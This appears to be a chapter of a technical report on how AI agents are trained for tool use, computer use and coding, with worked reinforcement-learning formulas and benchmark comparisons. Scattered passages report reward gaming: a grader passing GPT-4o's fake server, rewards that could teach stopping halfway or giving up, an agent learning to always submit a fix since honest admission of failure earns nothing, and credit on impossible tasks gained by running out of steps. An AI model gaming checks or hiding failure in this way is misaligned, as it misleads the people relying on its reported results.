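The model makes several attempts at each task from the same starting point, and training compares them with each other. *Qwen-CUA*, whose scores on desktop tests appear above, includes a standard formula for the comparison. If attempt $i$ in a group earns reward $r_i$, its group-relative advantage is

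$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two succeed with a reward of 1 while six fail with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Ignoring $\delta$, each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. In *Qwen-CUA*, every token the model wrote during an attempt has that attempt's advantage. Training makes tokens from the successes more likely and tokens from the failures less likely. As in imitation, the loss excludes text from the environment.

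If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so each advantage is $0/(0 + \delta) = 0$ and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true when every attempt succeeds, because no attempt is better than the rest.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^8$.

| Success rate on the task | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both successes and failures |
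|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 7.7% |

At a 1% success rate, more than nine groups in ten are wasted, so this kind of reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Larger groups help but require more compute. With 64 attempts per group, about 47% of groups would contain a success at the same 1% rate. Many of the tasks that agents failed in 2023 would have been poor training material for those models unless someone had first broken the tasks into easier parts.

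This is one reason for putting imitation first. Lai and colleagues call this stage a "cold start". They sort their training tasks into fully solved, partly solved and unsolved. For partly solved tasks, they fine-tune the model on existing trajectories and use it to generate more. For unsolved tasks, they have several strong models take turns choosing actions, which sometimes solves a task that no single model could. *Qwen-CUA* repeats the whole process, using each newly trained model to find tasks that have become learnable.

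Partial credit also helps, because the model can start learning from half-finished work. Suppose no attempt in a group of eight finishes the task, but one gets halfway and earns 0.5 while the others get 0. The mean is then 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.165, so the halfway attempt has an advantage of about 2.65. A single complete success among seven total failures would have the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. However, a careless choice of partial rewards might teach the model to stop halfway.

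Developers can't avoid the cost of generating fresh attempts by reusing GPT-4's or Claude's, which are suitable for imitation but not for this stage. The update in these methods compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. *What Broke & Why* explains that this calculation assumes the model being trained produced the attempts. The model therefore has to practise with working tools, and many copies of each tool must run at once without interfering with one another.

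Reinforcement learning can correct faults that recordings don't cover. A recording shows which tool the teacher used, but not what would have happened with another. If some of the eight attempts do a calculation by writing code and others do it in prose, and the ones with code succeed more often, training will favour code. An attempt that runs into an error and gets past it can receive as much reward as one that never had a problem, whereas repeating the failed command receives none. Lai and colleagues also give 0 to any badly formatted action, even in an attempt that succeeds.

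The method assigns credit to individual steps crudely. A failed attempt may include an excellent search, and training will discourage the search along with the mistake that followed. Over many groups, these errors should partly cancel out because good searches will appear more often in successful attempts. Mao and colleagues address the problem more directly by splitting a long task into smaller ones, each with its own checker. Before each small task, they restore the tools to an identical state and have the model try several continuations, then calculate the advantage for that task alone.

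### Training since 2025

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025 and since retired from ChatGPT, brought this kind of training to a widely used AI product. OpenAI (2025) said it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini when to use tools as well as how. For example, to forecast California's summer energy use, o3 could search for public data, write Python code to build the forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. OpenAI also said the model could adapt to what it found, for example by running new searches when the first ones weren't enough.

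That is the company's own account, and the announcement doesn't describe the training tasks or how OpenAI scored them. OpenAI also increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning about tenfold and let the model reason for longer. The release therefore shows that a leading developer had adopted the method, but not how much of o3's improvement came from practice with tools.

Chinese developers have published more, though often not enough for others to repeat the work. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a study of small agent models, notes that the technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading models describe synthetic data as the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. The developers did not release the data or details of how they made it.

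The practical work is easier to see in smaller projects. *ZGCM-1* collected trajectories of web research, software engineering and command-line work from many sources, which recorded calls in different ways. It converted them all to one structured format, checked that every call had a matching result, and removed written instructions that contradicted the format. One set of command-line recordings contained 22,309 trajectories, of which 15,748 had passed a checker, whereas Zeng and colleagues had used fewer than 2,000 trajectories in total.

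Mao and colleagues also build the practice environments. Their system uses public documentation of real tools to generate working imitations backed by databases, then links small tasks into longer ones that need several tools. A stronger model produces the trajectories that the student model imitates. When the stronger model fails a small task, the system restores the earlier state and retries only that part. This preserves the successful work but drops the failed attempt from the recording, which presumably leaves the student with fewer examples of recovery until reinforcement learning begins. The researchers ran the same tasks through three different scaffolds and found that this variety improved the trained model.

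The team also found many faults in the training material. An attempt can fail because a tool is broken, a task is impossible or a checker is wrong, and training then penalizes the model for correct behavior. The team used records of failed attempts to find and repair these faults. After three rounds of repairs, with the same tasks and number of attempts, the rate of tool-call errors in the trajectories selected for training fell by 45.5%. The trained model's scores on three tests rose by 3.7 to 5.3 points.

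Checkers can also pass work that should fail, as the automatic grader did when it accepted GPT-4o's server with no language model behind it. Such a mistake inflates one score in an evaluation, but in reinforcement learning it would give the fake server a positive advantage whenever genuine attempts failed, and the model would learn to build more fake servers.

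## How is a model trained to operate a graphical interface?

Function calls and terminal commands are text, which a language model already produces. Many desktop programs accept neither, and people use them by looking at a screen and moving a mouse. Developers train agents for these programs much as they train other tool-using models, first by imitation and then by scored practice, but the model also has to learn to read a screen and point at things on it.

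### One cycle of the loop

In one OSWorld task, the agent must reduce the brightness of a photo. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model might reason that the photo editor's colour menu should contain a brightness control, then write an action such as `Click(0.21, 0.04)`, which gives a position as fractions of the screen's width and height. The scaffold moves the pointer there, clicks, and sends back a new screenshot. If the menu has opened, the model looks for the brightness control. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or asks the user to intervene.

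The loop is the same as in *ReAct*, but a failed action is harder to notice. A bad function call usually returns an error message, while a missed click returns a screenshot that may look exactly like the last one. The screen can also change by itself while a program loads. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which describes the company's first system of this kind, compares the model's view to a flipbook. The model gets a series of screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

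Clicking also requires precision. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained to work from screenshots alone, and gives the example of a 10-by-10-pixel icon on a 1920-by-1080 screen. The icon covers about 1/20,000 of the screen, and a click just outside it may do nothing or press something else.

Screenshots use up the context window quickly. UI-TARS keeps all of its earlier reasoning and actions as text but only the last five screenshots. If an agent needs an invoice number it saw ten screens ago, it must have written the number down or must go back and look.

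Practice also takes a lot of computing resources, because every attempt needs its own computer. Developers use virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Lai and colleagues found that OSWorld's virtual machines used a lot of processing power and tended to freeze or lose their network connections when many ran at once.

### Early attempts

Researchers proposed this way of using a computer well before language models were good enough to make it practical. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues trained agents to complete web tasks with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers paid people online to write tasks and demonstrate them on real websites, and stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on an unchanging copy. The agents learned to complete a range of tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans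 remains large".

Reinforcement learning was difficult on these tasks because agents had few rewards to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) explains that one mistake in booking a flight can ruin the whole sequence, so an agent that starts by acting at random almost never earns a reward. The usual remedy was to begin with human demonstrations, but the 2017 project had only 17 hours of them. Agents trained only to imitate those demonstrations solved just 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random.

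DeepMind tried the same combination of methods with far more data. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours' worth. The tasks came from MiniWob++, a set of 104 small browser exercises such as clicking a button or filling in a form. The researchers trained the agent with imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time, and its average score matched the human average. Either method alone did much worse. They concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked enough human data, and performance was still improving at 400 times the size of earlier datasets.

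The exercises were very simple, though. Demonstrations averaged less than ten seconds each, and the agent's view was only 165 by 220 pixels. The agent also read the page's structure as text, and could type by choosing from strings that the task supplied. The team trained it from scratch with a vocabulary of 370 words, so it could fill in a flight-booking form but lacked the general knowledge, which a language model gets from pretraining, that it would have needed to plan a trip.

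Demonstrations are also tied to the interface in which people record them. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) reused DeepMind's recordings for an agent with a different browser controller. After discarding unsuccessful demonstrations, the team could convert only 81% of the rest. For example, people often copied text by highlighting it and dragging it into a field, which the new controller couldn't do.

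### Avoiding the screenshot

Many agents of 2023 and 2024 avoided the problem by giving a general-purpose model some other description of the screen. A web agent could read the page's code, and a desktop agent could read the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, menus and fields that an operating system provides for software such as screen readers. GPT-4 used an accessibility tree in the early OSWorld test.

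Qin and colleagues object that these descriptions are long, differ between platforms, and often require system permissions that an agent may not have. The descriptions can also leave out things a person would notice at once. For example, ARC Evals' browser converted pages to text and dropped their layout.

Another workaround keeps the screenshot but doesn't require the model to give a position. A program draws numbered marks on the buttons and fields, and the model answers with a number. This works only if the program can find those elements.

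A developer can also pair the general model with a separate grounding model, which turns an intended action into a screen position. For example, the general model decides to press "Save", and the grounding model returns the coordinates. ScreenSpot, a test of this skill, counts an answer as correct if the point lands inside the target's boundaries. In the results that Qin and colleagues collected, GPT-4o scored 18.3% on its own and 81.4% with the grounding model UGround.

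GPT-4o scored 5.0% on OSWorld from screenshots alone and 17.0% when the best grounding model in the comparison located where to click. It still failed about five tasks in six, so inaccurate clicking was only part of the problem. The rest may have been in how it planned or how well it understood what was on the screen.

Qin and colleagues favour training one model to do everything, from reading the screenshot to choosing where to click. In their view, a system of separate parts depends on workflows that experts design by hand, and tends to break on unfamiliar tasks. A single model can improve by training on more examples, but the examples have to show reading, reasoning and clicking together, and hardly anyone had recorded people's work that way.

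### From screenshot to action in one model

Qin and colleagues built UI-TARS from Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes images and text as input. They trained versions with up to 72 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens of interface data.

Much of this data is for training the model to read screens. The team collected screenshots with the type, text and boundaries of each element. The model practised describing single elements and whole screens. It also practised describing what had changed between two consecutive screenshots and identifying whether a click or key press had caused the change. In some pairs, the only change was an animation or a page refresh. An agent needs this skill to tell whether its last click worked.

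Grounding data is fairly cheap because software can generate most of it. Suppose a "Submit" button on a 1920 by 1080 screen has corners at (1700, 40) and (1860, 80). Its centre is at (1780, 60), and dividing by the width and height of the screen gives

$$\left(\frac{1780}{1920}, \frac{60}{1080}\right) \approx (0.927, 0.056).$$

A training example consists of a screenshot, a description such as "the Submit button at the top right", and the correct answer, which is two numbers giving the button's position as fractions of the screen's width and height. The same fractions are correct for a larger screen with the same layout.

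Recordings of whole tasks were much scarcer. The public datasets that the team combined had labels for 1.1 million desktop elements but no recorded desktop tasks. The team therefore built its own recording tool and had people carry out tasks on PCs. These tasks took about 15 steps on average.

These recordings contain the clicks but not the reasons for them. The team first had another model write a reason for each step, but that model was given the recorded action and could make up a justification to fit it. So the team also had an early version of UI-TARS propose a reason and an action without seeing the recorded action, and kept the reason only if the two actions matched.

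Careful recordings also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. To collect some, the team ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual PCs and had people correct its errors by writing both the action it should have taken and the best next step after the mistake. If the agent closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the next step would be to reopen the page.

The last stage used these corrections in direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ the mistaken action and $a'$ the corrected one. The loss for one pair is

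$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\pi_0(a' \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model must stay close to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the mistake, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.41. Ordinary imitation would only make the correction more likely, without using the mistake at all.

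With a limit of 15 steps, this stage raised the largest model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's from 17.7% to 18.7%. With 50 steps, the largest model reached 24.6%.

The scoring rules may have raised the agent's score slightly. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, which an agent gets right by reporting that they can't be done. Qin and colleagues counted an attempt as such a report if the agent never declared the task finished, so it could earn credit on an impossible task by running out of steps.

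### ComputerRL

In *UI-TARS*, people still corrected mistakes by hand. Lai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Z.ai, relied more on reinforcement learning. They also questioned whether an agent should do everything by clicking, since graphical interfaces are designed for people. Their agent can click, type, and call functions that act on a program directly.

Writing such functions by hand for every program would be slow, so the team had a language model do it. The model works out which operations a set of human-supplied example tasks requires and writes the missing functions in Python. It then tests them and uses the error messages to fix any that fail. In a spreadsheet, one call to such a function could replace a long series of menu clicks and cell selections.

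Adding these functions raised GPT-4o's OSWorld score from 11.2% to 26.2% without any further training. The gain was largest in the professional software category, where the score rose from 14.3% to 41.6%. The score rose from 6.2% to 27.9% in office programs, but only from 7.5% to 10.8% on tasks that involve several programs.

The team assembled about 8,000 tasks, each with a program to check the result. The imitation stage used more than 180,000 steps from successful attempts by other models. For reinforcement learning, the team built a lighter version of OSWorld's desktop and ran several thousand copies at once. The model earned a reward of 1 for each correctly formatted step in a successful attempt, and the team compared steps within a group using the method described in the previous section.

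After a few hundred training steps, the model stopped improving. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen, so repeated attempts at the same task were becoming alike, with little difference between them to learn from. The team tried loosening the limit on how much each update could change the model, which preserved more variety but made learning much slower.

Entropulse is an imitation step between two rounds of reinforcement learning. It trains the model on successful attempts from the first round, which would normally be thrown away. The attempts are chosen at random from the whole round because the model solved tasks in different ways at different times. The step needed no extra desktop time, and the second round earned higher rewards than continued training without it.

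The team measured each stage on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Stage | OSWorld, all tasks | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of other models | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| First reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 27.2% |

Imitating other models added 16.7 points, and the three later stages together added 13.9. But on tasks that involved several programs, the later stages produced over two-thirds of the gain.

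The best agent, which used a 9-billion-parameter model, reached 48.9% on OSWorld, and Lai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a "66% performance gain". They presumably mean a relative increase, in which case the agent would have scored about 29.5% before reinforcement learning ($48.9/1.66$) and gained about 19 points from it.

Not all of that score reflects skill with a screen. A second version of the agent, which used a 9-billion-parameter language model from a text-only family, scored 48.1%, almost as high as the version that could process images. It must have relied mostly on a text description of the desktop. The agent was also trained on a modified copy of the test desktop, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar software. UI-TARS used neither special functions nor text descriptions, so its lower scores are a purer measure of skill with a screen.

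### The first commercial systems

Anthropic released a public beta of computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. To click on something, the model counted how many pixels the pointer had to move across and down the screen. Anthropic says training it to count accurately was critical.

Anthropic also says it trained the model on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and gave it no internet access during training for safety reasons. The company was surprised by how quickly the model generalized to other software and retried when blocked. Such quick generalization would mean that a model with enough general knowledge needs far less practice than DeepMind's agent did. But Anthropic didn't publish the amount of training or compare the model's results on programs it had and hadn't trained on, so outsiders can't check how far the skill carried over.

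Qin and colleagues found that Claude's skill with graphical interfaces carried over less well to phones. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, Claude scored 27.9%, while GPT-4o scored 34.5% with the help of numbered marks. Qin and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but they reported much better results for Claude on websites, so a general bias against Claude doesn't explain the difference.

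On OSWorld, Claude scored 14.9% working from screenshots, nearly double the 7.7% of the next-best system that did the same. Its score rose to 22.0% when the limit was raised from 15 steps to 50. Claude was slow, couldn't yet drag or zoom, and made odd mistakes. During one demonstration it accidentally stopped the screen recording, and in another it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

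Anthropic supplied a text editor and a command line along with the screen tool, according to *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for that release. The developer's own program carried out the actions, as with function calling. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its 2026 models, says that Claude typically uses the same two tools alongside the screen.

OpenAI followed in January 2025 with its Computer-Using Agent, which it released in a product called Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes two kinds of training. Supervised learning, meaning training on examples with known answers, taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

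OpenAI compared the agent with earlier systems that used the same kind of interface, with a screen, mouse and keyboard:

| Test | Computer-Using Agent | Earlier best with a screen interface |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% |
| WebVoyager (tasks on live websites) | 87.0% | 56.0% |

Some of the test conditions favoured OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives a default limit of 200 steps, whereas Claude scored 22.0% with a limit of 50. Claude's score had risen from 14.9% when it was allowed more steps, so the two OSWorld scores aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI also moved the desktop's row of program icons from the left side of the screen to the right, after finding that this improved performance slightly, and its prompt advised the agent to copy and paste text instead of retyping it. Claude's 22.0% was also slightly out of date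 as the previous best, because UI-TARS had reached 24.6% the same month.

On WebArena, the agent received tips written for each website. The tips for the shop's administration pages explained where to find customer reviews, how to produce a report and which menu looked like a dropdown but wasn't. An agent without these tips would have to learn this by trial and error. On WebVoyager, OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks and warned that its results might not be comparable with earlier ones, which came from different sets of tasks.

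OpenAI's trials of Operator suggest how much such tips can matter. It asked the agent to find a concert hall in London with certain features at a certain price. When the prompt included a more exact time and a hint to look at the site's filters, the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 without them. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to make the WebArena result look somewhat generous. The OSWorld tips were general ones about passwords and permissions, and the 16-point lead on that benchmark is probably too large to come from test conditions alone.

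The trials also make Anthropic's report of easy generalization less certain. The agent created a shopping list in a task manager in all 10 attempts, but correctly formatted a short text in an unfamiliar web editor in only 4 of 10. OpenAI says the agent struggles with interfaces it rarely saw in training and falls back on trial and error. The agent was also imprecise at editing text in general, so unfamiliarity may not explain all the failures.

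In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing Operator's original GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3. Lai and colleagues list the o3 version at 42.9% on OSWorld.

OpenAI's developers trace this work directly to *World of Bits*. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu, who worked on the company's ChatGPT agent, says its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". The agent practised on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Its developers rewarded it for the final result and didn't tell it when to use each tool. Chu's colleague Issa Fulford says the model had to be able to complete basic tasks before this training could begin, which the agents of 2017 mostly couldn't do. Chu guessed that the computing power used for training had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017.

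## How much does training on tools add to the same underlying model?

The companies that built the first computer-use products changed the model, the training and the test conditions together, so their scores can't be used to isolate the effect of training. A matched comparison isolates it by changing only the training and keeping the underlying model and the interface the same. Outsiders can't freely retrain leading commercial models, so few such comparisons exist for them, and most of the good evidence comes from open models.

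### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR's tests of GPT-4, published in March 2024, are the most useful comparison on a leading model of 2023. They covered three versions: the base model, the March 2023 release, and the June 2023 update. OpenAI had trained the later two further, but as far as METR could tell, all three came from the same pretrained model. METR left out the newer GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different pretrained model.

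All three ran in the same simple scaffold. It offered a command line and Python, described them in a short prompt, and searched the model's text for commands, much as ARC Evals' scaffolds had. The agent completed 5% of the tasks with the base model and 30% with the June version, with 95% margins of error of 2 and 6 points. The gain was 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold.

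METR then kept the June version and improved the agent around it. It replaced the text commands with function calls, then added tools for browsing, viewing images and editing files. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them.

| What METR changed | What stayed the same | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training | Pretrained model and simple scaffold | 5% to 30% |
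| Function calls, more tools, and a reward model to choose actions | June version of GPT-4 | 30% to 38% |

The margin of error on the 38% was also 6 points. If the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be about $\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5$ points, slightly more than the gain. METR reported that the gain was not statistically significant. The switch from text commands to function calls was only one of the three changes behind the 8-point gain. Unless one of the others lowered the score, the new format made little difference by itself.

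The 26 points can't be attributed to training on tools alone, because OpenAI's post-training also taught the model to follow instructions and answer helpfully. A base model may respond to a task description by continuing the document, perhaps with more instructions. The June version was the first that OpenAI trained in function calling, but METR's simple scaffold didn't use that format, so the training could help there only if it carried over to plain-text commands.

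The base model's score is so low that it may mostly reflect trouble taking part in the test. GPQA, a set of hard science questions that normally have four answer choices, made up a fifth of the weight in METR's task set. If METR kept the choices, an agent that guessed every time would have earned about $0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%$ overall from GPQA alone.

METR had also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, which included a short demonstration of how an agent behaves. It warned that more work on the prompt would probably raise the score and shrink the gap. Its choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. For some groups of tasks, METR first ran an agent on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the group only if that agent sometimes succeeded, which favours tasks a post-trained GPT-4 can do.

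The set had 195 tasks. Some were close to what ARC Evals had in mind, such as repairing a server fault or keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down, but question-answering and reasoning tasks made up 61% of the weight.

In its 2023 tests, ARC Evals ran its agents on versions of GPT-4 and Claude that were not raw base models, so its poor results already included at least part of the gain METR measured from post-training. METR's result shows that post-training can matter as much as a new generation of model, but it doesn't show what changed after 2023.

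ARC Evals' own comparison, between an early version of GPT-4 and the one OpenAI launched, is rougher because the launch version also had a longer context window. The longer window alone could help an agent, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of further training.

METR tentatively concluded from its second result that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model for agency, dramatically improving it further does not seem easy. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning, and it had not tried fine-tuning on human demonstrations of agent tasks. It still expected substantial room for improvement. Later studies with full access to a model's weights could test how much.

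### A browser without the training to use it

OpenAI's BrowseComp, a test from April 2025, suggests that a tool may add little to a model that hasn't learned to use it well. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-4o answered under 1% of them without a browser and about 2% with one. Deep research, an agent OpenAI had trained to browse, answered about half.

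Deep research and GPT-4o aren't a matched comparison, because deep research runs on a version of o3, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 answered about 10% of the questions without a browser, so a better reasoner starts well ahead of GPT-4o. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained deep research on data meant to teach this kind of task. That is fair for testing whether practice helps, but the score probably overstates how well the agent would do at kinds of research it hadn't practised. The firmest finding is that access to a browser added only between one and two points to GPT-4o's score.

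### Coding agents

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) at Nebius AI made a much closer comparison in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They tested one open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on SWE-bench Verified at each stage of its training. The scaffold was SWE-agent, which gives the model shell commands, a file editor, search commands and a command for submitting its work. The agent learned only from its own attempts and the tests that scored them, with no examples from a stronger model.

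The practice problems came from a public collection of 21,336. The team dropped those with vague descriptions, very large fixes or faulty tests, and ran each remaining test suite 50 times to catch any that gave inconsistent results. This left 7,249 problems.

Before training, the model solved 11.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Its main weaknesses were poor instruction following and badly formatted commands. The team ran it ten times on every practice problem, for about 72,500 attempts, and kept the 6,548 that passed the tests. The team then fine-tuned the model on these successes, excluding from the loss any turn that had caused a formatting error.

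Reinforcement learning came next, with ten attempts per problem and the group-relative advantage described earlier. The reward also included a penalty for long attempts. If $r$ is 1 when the fix passes the tests and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of steps taken, $L$ is the length at which the penalty starts, and $T$ is the maximum length, then the reward is

$$R = r + \min\left(0, \frac{L - n}{T - L}\right).$$

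Suppose $L$ is 40 and $T$ is 80. A fix that passes after 30 steps earns 1, and one that passes after 60 steps earns 0.5. A failed attempt earns 0 if it ends early and −1 if it uses all 80 steps. The penalty lets the model learn even when all ten attempts fail, as long as some used more steps than others. It might also teach the model to give up early on a hard problem.

The researchers tested each stage on SWE-bench Verified and on newer problems from May and June, which they had kept out of training. The figures are average success rates for a single attempt.

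| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | May problems | June problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, shorter context | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, longer context | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The score on SWE-bench Verified more than tripled. Scores on the newer problems more than doubled, so the model is unlikely to have simply memorised published fixes. About a third of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from the stage meant to fix formatting and the rest came later, so most of the improvement was in something other than writing commands correctly.

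The rise from 20.5% to 35.7% is the cleanest comparison, because the team tested both versions with the same context length of about 65,000 tokens. In the last stage, the team doubled both the context length and the number of turns the agent could take, so the final 3.3-point gain may come partly from those changes. The last stage made no clear difference on the newer problems.

Golubev and colleagues also measured how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, this rose from 31.0% to 58.4% after training, so the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in all ten attempts. But on the two sets of newer problems, the original model solved 40.0% and 36.6% in ten attempts, slightly more than the trained model solved in one. Some of the training's effect was to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

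The 2023 agents often got stuck repeating themselves, and one experiment found that filtering the training data can make this problem worse. Attempts that overrun the context window are commonly discarded because they are thought to add noise. In many of these attempts, the agent was stuck in a loop. Discarding them removed the examples that would have penalised looping, so the agent could loop more often as training went on.

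Training also taught the agent to always submit a fix, even one that was unlikely to work, because the reward depends on passing the tests and an honest admission of failure earns nothing.

### Imitating a stronger coder

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a stronger teacher in an earlier study, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They built 2,438 practice problems from 11 Python projects, none of which appears in SWE-bench. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model, on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6% in the same scaffold, OpenHands, which supplies a command line and a file editor.

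Before training, this model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same action three times in a row, on 29.4% of the problems. Fine-tuning reduced looping by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points in nearly every model and test the researchers tried. An agent that stops looping has more chances to edit the code, and after training fewer attempts ended without an edit. Some of the gain probably came from reduced looping rather than better programming.

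Four studies, including this one, started from the same 32-billion-parameter coding model and trained it to imitate stronger ones. Golubev and colleagues collected their results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Trained agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | 6.4% | 38.0% |
| R2EGym-Agent | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-Gym | 7.0% | 20.6% |

The starting model is the same in every row, so the scaffold and test settings must explain why its score before training varies from 6.4% to 14.3%. A study that starts with a poorly suited scaffold will report a larger gain, because some of the training teaches the model to cope with the scaffold. Even so, the lowest score after training is well above the highest score before it.

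The gains are not always this large. In the same collection, reinforcement learning improved the 14-billion-parameter agent SkyRL only from 18.0% to 21.6%, while the 32-billion-parameter DeepSWE went from 23.0% to 42.2%. Both started from newer models than the four above, and neither learned from a stronger model. The amount and quality of training evidently matter, and "training on tools" can mean anything from a few hundred recordings to months of work.

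Newer work reports gains of a similar size from models that start higher. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a way to turn real code projects into practice problems at very large scale, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the test in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. Using the peak slightly overstates the gain, because it is the best point on a curve of test scores. The starting model was already fairly capable at this kind of work, so the ten points reflect only what further training added.

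### Computer use

Lai and colleagues' result is still one of the better-matched ones for graphical interfaces. Their 14-billion-parameter model tripled its OSWorld score over four stages of training. In the largest recent comparison, *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) tests Alibaba's agent and the company's general-purpose model, Qwen3.7, through the same screenshot-only interface.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA |
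|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Short desktop tasks | 73.3 | 86.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | Long office tasks | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | The same tasks | 22.5 | 48.4 |
| WebArena | Tasks on copies of websites | 46.2 | 64.2 |
| ScienceBoard | Research software | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| MacAgentBench | Mac applications | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| MyPCBench | One simulated person's files and accounts | 51.6 | 58.7 |

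The Qwen team built about 40,000 practice tasks, each with its own checker. Some teach the agent to operate a particular application. Others leave out information that only a simulated user has, so the agent must notice what is missing and ask. A third group consists of long jobs that move between applications. The team split these into phases and saved the machine's state after each one, so it could check each phase separately and start the next from a known point. People also recorded work in specialised software, such as design tools and the 3D program Blender, where an agent would rarely succeed by trial and error.

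The improvement on OSWorld 2.0 looks out of proportion to the others, a sevenfold rise where the short tasks improved by less than a fifth. A simple model explains much of it. Suppose that a task has 27 checkpoints, the average for this test, that an agent must pass them in order, and that it gets no further after its first failure. If it passes each with probability $p$, then

$$\text{binary} = p^{27}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{27}\sum_{k=1}^{27} p^k.$$

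A binary score of 2.5% requires $p \approx 0.872$, and one of 18.5% requires $p \approx 0.939$. These values predict partial scores of about 25% and 47%, close to the 22.5% and 48.4% the team reported. Real checkpoints aren't equally hard and don't always come in order, so the fit may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how an agent could finish seven times as many long tasks after halving its failure rate at each checkpoint, from about 13% to 6%.

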